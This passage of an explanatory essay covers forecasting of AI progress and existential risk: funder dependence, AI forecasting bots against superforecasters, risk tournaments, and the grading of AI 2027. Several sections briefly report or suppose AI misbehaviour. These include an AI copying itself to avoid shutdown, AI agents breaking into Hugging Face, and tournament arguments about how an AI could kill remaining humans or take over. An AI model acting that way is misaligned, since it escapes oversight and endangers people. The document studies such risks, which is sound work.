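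These two remarks, made three years apart, are unusually direct testimony that a grantee watched what he said about a funder. They don't show that anyone at Open Philanthropy asked him to, or would have punished him for criticism. Not knowing how it would react was enough to make him careful. The funder also lost out, because few people knew the field as well as Sempere did, and his criticism would have been most useful while the programme could still change.

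Similar worries existed elsewhere in the movement. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding a handful of smaller causes that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the unwelcome surprise. On the EA Forum, a commenter who was evidently Dustin Moskovitz agreed with another person that his decisions had a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff. He said he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it. He also pointed out that many of the staff disagreed with him and still wanted to work with the people affected. That may reassure grantees about their relations with the staff, but they would still lose their funding if the donor decided to stop.

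Dependence on one funder also makes it hard to plan a career, because a forecaster whose grant ends has few other funders to ask. Sempere dealt with this partly by keeping his costs low. He lives in Paraguay, where he says $7,500 will employ a decent worker for a year and $50,000 will buy a flat. He had considered trading on prediction markets if Sentinel failed, but thought it would take too much time. He has also asked readers to subscribe so that he can judge whether the newsletter is worth continuing.

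The brief has 39 subscribers who each pay $670, so no single cancellation would end it. A writer who lives on subscriptions can still lose them by boring or annoying readers, but is freer to criticise a foundation than a writer who is funded by one.

### Investing on a forecast

Sempere has also begun to buy shares and small stakes in friends' businesses. He writes that he could probably have retired by now if he had started five years earlier. He likes shares because they reward people who back a project early, while a charity has to keep "begging people for money".

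Sempere also has a theoretical reason. People can bet on a prediction market without anyone using the price to decide anything, whereas an investor who forecasts that a company will succeed acts on that forecast by funding the company. Sempere thinks this solves one of the oldest problems in forecasting, which is getting forecasts used. But it works only for forecasts that somebody can profit from, and a correct warning about a pandemic may not be one of them.

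Some people who forecast advanced AI have made a lot of money from it. Jonas Vollmer, a member of the AI Futures Project's founding team, works for Macroscopic Ventures, an investment firm that bought a stake in Anthropic early. Alexander called this a "more practical form of successful AI forecasting" on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast in April 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. By November 2026 the company was worth at least eighteen times as much, although an early investor's stake will have grown less because Anthropic issued new shares in the meantime.

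Leopold Aschenbrenner worked for the FTX Future Fund and then for OpenAI. In 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and started a hedge fund of the same name to invest accordingly. Critics pointed out that he now had a financial stake in the forecast he was presenting to the public and the government. If investors and officials believed that a race to AGI was under way, they would spend more on chips and power, and the companies that sell them would gain.

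An investor does at least lose money when he is wrong, which addresses Hanson's complaint that experts face no penalty for their errors. But profits are a poor test of a forecast about AGI. AI shares can soar because other investors are excited, even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2045, and they can crash a year before a correct forecast comes true. The markets Hanson proposed would instead pay out based on the event itself.

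The dispute over the Macroscopic stake closely resembles the one over Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, except that the investors also became richer. They can answer that their profits can now pay for safety work.

Mechanize caused more anger. Three researchers from Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded the company in April 2025. It builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can practise office and programming tasks, and it eventually aims to automate all work. Epoch's 2025 grant from Open Philanthropy, which was classed as work on AI risk, had begun two months earlier. Critics complained that donors who wanted the world to be ready for AI had paid to train people who would make it arrive sooner.

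The founders had a different view of what was good for the world. They expected automation to make people enormously richer and thought delaying it would be harmful. Epoch also publishes its research, so any AI company could already use it. Still, a donor can't easily prevent this kind of outcome, because someone who knows which obstacles are holding AI back knows both what to warn about and what to build, and companies pay much better for building.

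### Why so many of the questions are about AI

Bettors and hedge funds know what an accurate forecast is worth to them, so sports and finance attract most of the private money for forecasting. People who run hospitals or charities may also face uncertain decisions, but they rarely have a budget for forecasts and may not know how to use a probability.

AI is the main exception. Google DeepMind, for example, has used superforecasters to predict the risks from one of its models. Funders also want timelines to help plan their grants. AI forecasts have a ready audience too. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026), Alexander writes that politicians are hard to persuade to take forecasts seriously, but that rationalists and effective altruists, who are the people most involved in AI safety, are easy to persuade.

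The buyers and the forecasters often belong to the same community. This makes forecasts about AI easy to sell, but sales within the community are weak evidence that outsiders would want them. The overlap also influences what people learn. A young forecaster who is equally good at epidemics and computer chips will find more grants and jobs if she chooses chips, and the closure of Coefficient's Forecasting Fund has strengthened that incentive.

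### AI systems against human forecasters

People who are paid to forecast AI now have to compete with AI forecasting systems. These usually consist of one or more large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, inside a program that searches for news, collects probabilities from several models and combines them. Developers can also test a system repeatedly on past events, which doesn't work with people because they can't forget what happened. The developers give the system only the information available on some past date, see how well it would have done, change its instructions and repeat the test.

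| Test in 2026 | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus bot tournament, spring | A team of ten Pro Forecasters | People slightly ahead, but the gap could be chance |
| Metaculus Cup, spring | Anyone who entered | People first and second, an AI third |
| ForecastBench, July | Superforecasters' answers from 2024 | Several AI systems about level with them |
| Metaculus Cup, summer | Anyone who entered | AIs first, second and fifth |

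The spring tournament is the most careful of these comparisons. Metaculus combined the best bots' forecasts into one team and the Pros' forecasts into another, then compared the teams on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means a tie, the bots scored −1.25, with a margin of error from −4.87 to 2.37. The bots had scored −20.03 in the previous contest with Pros, in the second quarter of 2025. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

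The humans did better in the individual rankings, where nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. Individual rankings depend more on luck than the team comparison does, but this result is still a reason not to dismiss the best human forecasters. In February, Metaculus had projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made the stronger claim that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench is the institute's continuing test of AI forecasters. Its superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer ones. It admitted that this estimate becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with human forecasters for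 the autumn.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objected at once in *Not So Fast*. It said that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are a large part of what makes them good. In its own small sample of client work, it had not found AI to be as accurate. It also cited a *Financial Times* test on American interest rates in which an AI did as well as the market, whereas superforecasters have usually beaten the market. Before one meeting in September 2025, the superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, the market put the probability in the low 90s, and the AI's forecast at one point fell below 90%. The cut came, but their certainty would have been a very large error if it hadn't.

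Good Judgment's best point is that AI forecasters can copy market prices. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and shows the AI the current price. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it was doing little more than repeating them. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested all 527 forecasters on the site in August and found none that clearly beat the price it was given, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. People pay consultants to answer questions that have no market, and an AI that repeats market prices is no use for those.

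In the Metaculus Cup, entrants forecast a few dozen events, such as the price of oil, and earn more points the earlier their forecasts become accurate. On 5 September a bot won the summer edition, the first to win in any season. Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

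Luck plays a large part in a contest with so few questions, and the people who enter aren't always the world's best forecasters. The winning systems are also better than ordinary AI. In the spring Cup, a general AI model with a simple set-up came 33rd, ahead of nearly all of the 1,130 people who entered. But *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that only 54 people had answered most of the questions, and that 33rd place is below the middle of that group.

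Clients may also have reason to want some people on a panel even if AI becomes more accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of three older models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a typical crowd. Three AIs that agree an event is unlikely may all be making the same mistake, so a client who consults them gets much less than three independent opinions. Newer models may differ more, but the companies still train them on much of the same text.

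### What is left for people to do

Price may matter more than these small differences in accuracy. Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources and estimated 7% in five minutes, for $8. Preseen's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement doesn't prove that any of them is right, but few clients will pay $10,000 for a panel whose answer is perhaps slightly better.

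The start-ups already have customers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are the quickest to buy because they can soon profit from a good forecast. Mantic, a British company, forecasts new regulations for a large American firm and has worked for the British government. Researchers also use the systems. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares the forecasts of Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch with those of experts.

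Some forecasters now work with their AI competitors. One of them, who writes the newsletter *Telling the Future*, argued in 2025 that AI couldn't match the best people on social and political questions. A year later he was working with Preseen and had changed his mind. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes an AI that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour it can do research that would take him a week. He still sees it make mistakes with probability, rely too much on its own reasoning and miss connections, but he points out that people do too.

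For now, many people work alongside AI systems. Good Judgment uses AI to draft questions and reports but keeps people involved in all its client work. A forecaster at Mantic treats the output of the company's AI like a colleague's opinion. Sentinel wants its forecasters to spend less time researching and more time deciding what its software should monitor. This work takes skill, but a company may need only one person where it used to need ten.

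People probably keep an advantage over AI in forecasts that run for years, though AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. People also seem better at conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect crime. About a year before Alexander's November post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters but expected it to improve gradually. Researchers will also employ good human forecasters for a while to compare the AI with.

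Cheap forecasts could also create demand, because charities and small firms that never considered hiring a panel can now ask dozens of questions. Someone has to choose those questions and explain the answers. Superforecasters would be well qualified, but clients may decide that their own staff can do it. FutureSearch's co-founder says that Tom Liptay, the company's superforecaster, knows he is "not secure in his job".

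Independent trading is becoming a less reliable fallback for people who lose such jobs. One of Preseen's founders expects AI systems to dominate Kalshi and Polymarket soon, which would leave little profit for people who trade there without AI.

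## Forecasting studies of AI risk and their track record

Open Philanthropy's staff estimated AI risk themselves, so critics could reply that they already believed in it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking people with good forecasting records and people who study the dangers for their estimates, and offered them money to persuade one another. The two groups' estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century differed by a factor of about eight, and few people changed their minds. The outcomes of some of the easier questions they answered are now known.

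### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general, most of whom worked at universities, research labs or think tanks. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first made forecasts alone, then debated online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then paired each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined groups debated again and revised their forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

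Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Question | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
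| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median estimates of the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Participants who thought the risk from AI was high tended to think the same of pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may come from how dangerous people think the world is in general.

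Teams wrote down their main arguments. Those who doubted that AI could kill everyone argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and might need to succeed only once. Participants also disagreed about whether people would keep AI away from critical systems because it was risky, or hand those systems over because AI would run them much more efficiently.

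Despite their different forecasts, both groups would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. The only exception was a survey after the tournament on how to divide $50 billion if nobody were spending anything on such risks. In that survey, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the time.

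A low forecast therefore isn't necessarily a reason against funding AI safety. In the worked example about Karnofsky's premises, a 0.5% risk of extinction gave a cost of $200 per life when future generations count. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, the cost is about $260, and with the experts' 3% it is about $33. The other figures in that example were invented, but its result depends much less on whether the superforecasters or the experts are right than on whether future generations count.

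### Who took part, and why so few changed their minds

The experts were not independent of effective altruism. In a comment on the institute's announcement, a reader quoted a passage from the full report saying that 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attending a meetup is a weak tie, and the 42% includes experts who didn't work on AI. Still, a donor who cites the experts' 3% forecast as outside support for EA's views is relying partly on other effective altruists.

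The organisers also had trouble finding experts who would commit so much time, and 51% of the experts who started dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader guessed that the experts who agreed to take part were unusually open to strange ideas and therefore more worried about AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term political and economic questions, but there is little evidence that their skill extends to AI or to forecasts about 2100.

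Several participants blamed the format for the lack of persuasion. They debated in written comments, mostly with anonymous users. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the subject by then. Another wanted to set up calls to find out what people were really assuming.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a less flattering explanation. People who carefully weigh the same evidence should move closer together, but people who look for evidence that they are right may not, especially if nobody can prove them wrong for decades. In support, the researchers found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried other people were, and made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. The overestimates do suggest bias, but one would also expect extreme forecasts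 only for distant dates from somebody who honestly thinks that AI will seem fairly harmless until it suddenly becomes very dangerous.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, a smaller and more structured debate in which people who disagree work together to find out why and look for evidence that would change their minds. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, debated eleven experts who were concerned about AI risk and had been recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists. Open Philanthropy also funded the study, so the concerned group's views are those of people close to the funder and may differ from those of AI experts in general.

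The work lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change was due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

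Misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked participants for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. In its example of a fairly good crux, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. These figures are consistent with her original estimate, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

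One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR or a similar AI-testing group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two sides mostly wanted different evidence. Concerned participants cared about progress in alignment research, while sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI that tried to gain power. Neither side would learn much from AI's near-term effects on the economy.

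In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This was a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour, which the sceptics had said they would find more persuasive than theory, though it was not quite the event in METR's question. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would show whether the incident persuaded them.

The sceptics and the concerned group made surprisingly similar forecasts on some questions. The median sceptic thought there was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant said 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity at some point in the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

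The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. A test result in 2030 can't easily refute either starting point. The sceptics still took the risk seriously, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

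### Scoring a forecast of extinction

Ordinary tournaments score forecasters once the outcome is known, which works badly for small probabilities. Under Brier scoring, a forecaster's average penalty for stating the wrong probability is the square of her error. If the true chance of extinction is 0.4%, a forecaster who says 3% is off by 0.026, so on average she scores about 0.0007 points worse than one who says 0.4%. In the middle weeks of the Good Judgment Project's questions, superforecasters beat untrained people who worked alone by about 0.10 points on the same scale, a gap roughly 150 times as large.

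A single outcome also provides very little information about which forecast is right. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who started out thinking the 0.4% and 3% forecasts equally likely to be right should give the lower one a 50.7% chance. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare them. A hundred similar, independent risks would be a real test, because the higher forecast implies about three disasters and the lower one probably none, but there is only one AI transition.

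Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scoring, which uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes extreme mistakes more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who calls an event impossible gets an infinitely bad score if it happens, while the Brier score has a maximum penalty. Under logarithmic scoring, saying 0.4% when the truth is 3% also worsens the expected score about twice as much as saying 3% when the truth is 0.4%, while the Brier score treats the two errors as equally bad.

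Some scholars want to penalize underestimates more than overestimates, because ignoring a real danger is worse than preparing for a false one. Karger and his co-authors reject this approach because it would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate the risk. They would rather collect honest estimates and let governments decide how cautious to be. Logarithmic scoring gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe, but their forecasts can be scored only once the outcome is known.

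People's estimates of small probabilities may not even be stable enough to score. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered with odds, such as "1 in a million", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered with percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the answer format would affect tournament participants much less, since most experts already had an opinion and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an eightfold change in an expert's answer would be as large as the whole gap between experts and superforecasters.

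### Early signs and other people's forecasts

One partial substitute for waiting to see whether long-term forecasts come true is to look for short-term events that make the distant danger more or less likely. These events should be closely related to the danger but not to one another, so that each adds information. People who disagree about the danger should also forecast them differently. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI gave mostly similar forecasts for 45 shorter-term indicators, so the outcomes would not make either side much more credible.

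The other substitute is reciprocal scoring, in which the organisers divide good forecasters into separate teams and score each person on how well she predicts the other team's median forecast. She can get a score within days, even for a question about 2100. If she expects the other team to work hard and judge well, her best guess about its forecast is usually her best guess about the truth.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021 they asked for forecasts of ten quantities at the end of that month, including oil prices and Covid cases. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first competed for prizes for forecasts close to the real outcomes. The second, under reciprocal scoring, competed for prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third knew its prizes would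 be awarded at random. The first two groups were almost equally accurate and did better than the third. When the researchers scored the full range of possibilities people gave, the first group did slightly better than the second.

This is good evidence that the method makes people try, at least when the answer is less than a month away. The method can't reveal a mistake that everybody shares, because a forecaster who expects the other team to be wrong scores better by copying the error. Someone who knows an important fact also has a reason to ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't heard of it. The researchers suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

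In the persuasion tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who best predicted the others' answers were less worried about AI. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median extinction risk of 0.088% by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%.

The superforecasters' higher scores may reflect how well they knew the other participants as much as how much they knew about AI. Hadshar points out that they were no better than experts at predicting what experts would say. They scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The scores may therefore support the sceptics less than they first appear to.

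### What happened to the short-term questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
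| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In all four cases, AI did better than most participants had expected. The experts had given the actual results a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

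The experts were too optimistic about other technologies. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did, while the superforecasters expected 32 times as much. The experts' better record on AI may therefore come partly from a habit of expecting technology to advance quickly.

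Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Typical members of both did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change or one that continues the current trend. The group medians were considerably more accurate than individual forecasts and perhaps beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, for every risk the institute examined. Before these results came out, one reader had noticed that some forecasters with excellent records in Scott Alexander's 2023 contest, such as the Samotsvety team, were more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. The reader acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that personal ties may have influenced who was in it. The institute's data cover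 far more people, but 38 questions, most of them not about AI, are still a weak test.

Forecasters also sometimes overestimate AI progress. In a later survey about 2025, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to reach 88% by the end of the year. It reached 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. However, two people can expect the same scores and disagree about when human-level AI will arrive if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of real work.

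More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### The expert panel

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts and superforecasters about AI to track how their forecasts change. For the spring 2026 round, the institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

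The experts' combined answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters had been more doubtful than the experts about AI progress in 2022, but this time they gave a slightly higher probability. The definitions and participants have changed, so this doesn't prove that superforecasters learned from their mistakes. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

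Settling the question by the panel's opinion avoids an argument about what counts as AGI, but it also means that participants are partly forecasting how they and their colleagues will interpret the term.

### AI 2027 and its timeline model

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025, tells a detailed story about a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI takes over all coding work early in 2027. Superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

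Kokotajlo and Lifland both had good forecasting records. Lifland was first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, as he and Kokotajlo mentioned when they posted the scenario on the EA Forum. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander praised Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast as almost entirely right but also listed some misses. Kokotajlo had expected AI to beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, three years later than it did, and had predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

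Lifland and his co-authors never thought the whole AI 2027 scenario was likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explains that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it was. Each extra detail makes the whole scenario less likely, just as each extra step lowers the final probability in Carlsmith's calculation. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but by publication Alexander was adding "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

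The dates came partly from a model that uses METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete with a certain reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The modellers estimated the current horizon, how fast it was doubling, and the horizon AI would need to do all of an AI company's programming. They also allowed for AI speeding up the research. They ran the model many times with different inputs to get a range of dates, and the scenario follows a run in which coding is fully automated in March 2027.

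In many of the runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The blogger titotal objected to this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes four and a half and the third about four. Ten doublings take 33 months, twenty take 44, and an infinite number would take only 50. An AI that started with a horizon a thousand times shorter would need twenty doublings instead of ten, but would reach the same level just 11 months later. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be 50 months.

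The date depends largely on the assumption about acceleration and surprisingly little on the measurements of current AI. titotal thought the authors had too little evidence for that assumption, and also found that a curve they had shown publicly didn't match their model.

The forecast's main defence of accelerating growth was that the skills needed for longer and longer projects overlap. Someone who can manage a one-month project may need to learn little more to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require new abilities. An AI better than people at tasks of any length would also have an unlimited horizon, so growth has to accelerate at some point if such an AI ever arrives. This is a reasonable argument that growth will accelerate, but it doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% is the right figure.

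The AI Futures Project accepted that the published graph was wrong. It released a new model in December 2025, and its authors' timelines became longer over that year.

### Grading AI 2027

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each numerical prediction, they calculated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. Their overall figure was about 65%.

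| Measure | AI 2027 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's head start | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined the results. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. That reason is sensible, and averaging this way gave them a worse grade, but an outsider might have chosen different categories.

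The graph error also affects this comparison. Progress in METR's time horizons was 66% as fast as in the originally published graph, but 104% as fast as in a corrected run of the same model. AI therefore looks either well behind *AI 2027* or slightly ahead of it, depending on which curve a reader uses.

The scenario's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research did badly, which the AI Futures Project attributes to starting from too high a figure for early 2025. When the scenario came out, METR had not yet published its randomised trial, in which open-source programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools. The project has since lowered its estimate for early 2025, so its figure for the end of the year was about the same as its original figure for the beginning.

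At 65% of the original pace, the change from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

The scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic's offer price in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion, less than predicted but about three times the $500 billion that OpenAI was worth a year earlier. One of the graders wrote in a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

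The scenario has also provoked forecasts from sceptics. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI won't be meaningfully improving itself. Forecasters may well disagree in January 2028 about whether this was right, because the piece doesn't define "scary" or "meaningfully" as precisely as a tournament would.

### From capabilities to risk

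Good forecasts of revenue and test scores are evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive. They bear mainly on the first of Carlsmith's six premises, that people will be able to build such systems. The other five concern what people and AI systems will do once that is possible. A LessWrong commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* wrote, "We can't grade 'the model was aligned' until something goes properly wrong."

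Superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, so they should probably raise their estimates of the risk by 2100 somewhat. For a rough idea of how much, we can use a follow-up question in which the tournament's organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median 1% chance of extinction by 2100. During the tournament, the same people's median for extinction from AI had been 0.225%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

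Even when superforecasters accept an early date for AGI, they consider extinction about a sixth as likely as the experts do. Both sides in the adversarial collaboration were also almost certain of powerful AI by 2100, yet their final estimates of the risk were 0.12% and 20%. Most of that gap comes from different beliefs about whether AI will acquire dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone and how well society will respond. The questions resolved so far hardly test any of these beliefs.

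## What ethnographers, journalists and political critics found

Forecasting studies test whether people close to effective altruism are right about AI, but researchers and journalists outside the movement have more often asked how its ideas spread, who pays to spread them and who benefits. They have documented many of the payments, especially in Washington, but have found it harder to show what effect the money had.

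### Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

The main academic study is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and several colleagues began at Princeton. It appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", by which they mean a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Newcomers learn what to worry about and which kinds of argument the others will accept.

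They illustrate the idea with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student club, as many newcomers do, and ends up building language models at a technology company. Eventually she realises that the community that shaped her decisions is also influencing companies, journalists and politicians.

Ahmed's interest began in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was reaching a group she had long known as small and close-knit. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she told the podcast host Hendrix (2024) that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to get out of teaching for a term without looking into the fund's aims. She also kept meeting people in EA-branded clothes who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

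The researchers studied the community's forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers and prize competitions. According to Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed presented the work in progress, the ways the community recruits people and produces knowledge reinforce each other. For example, career advice sends people into research, and their papers give the forums more to discuss. Prizes can draw in outsiders, but in the Future Fund's AI contest, even entrants who disagreed with the fund had to argue about probabilities that Beckstead had chosen.

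The study claims that forecasting helps the community develop its ideas, pass them on and stay together. This could be true even if the forecasts were excellent. When 80,000 Hours tells students that AGI may arrive within ten years, it gives them a reason to change careers, and those who do so join people who rely on the same forecasts. Because the study describes how forecasting works in the community and doesn't score any predictions, it can't show that the forecasts are wrong or that people believe them mainly because their friends do.

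The study also lacks a comparison group. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to look closely at the AI ethics community, which works mainly on the harm AI already does and may be just as close-knit. They note that members of the safety community work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. These jobs give members a chance to influence policy, but a list of jobs can't show how often they succeed.

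Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue, told Hendrix that its papers had had trouble finding a publisher. Earlier reviewers had called some of them too negative or too quick to generalise about people. Burrell and Metcalf argue in *Introduction for the special issue of "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power"* (2024) that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. Those limits may explain why the reviewers resisted, but the reviewers may also have found real weaknesses. The contributors then reviewed one another's papers, so the published versions had to satisfy people who already shared many of their concerns, and critics of AI safety research object to something similar in that field.

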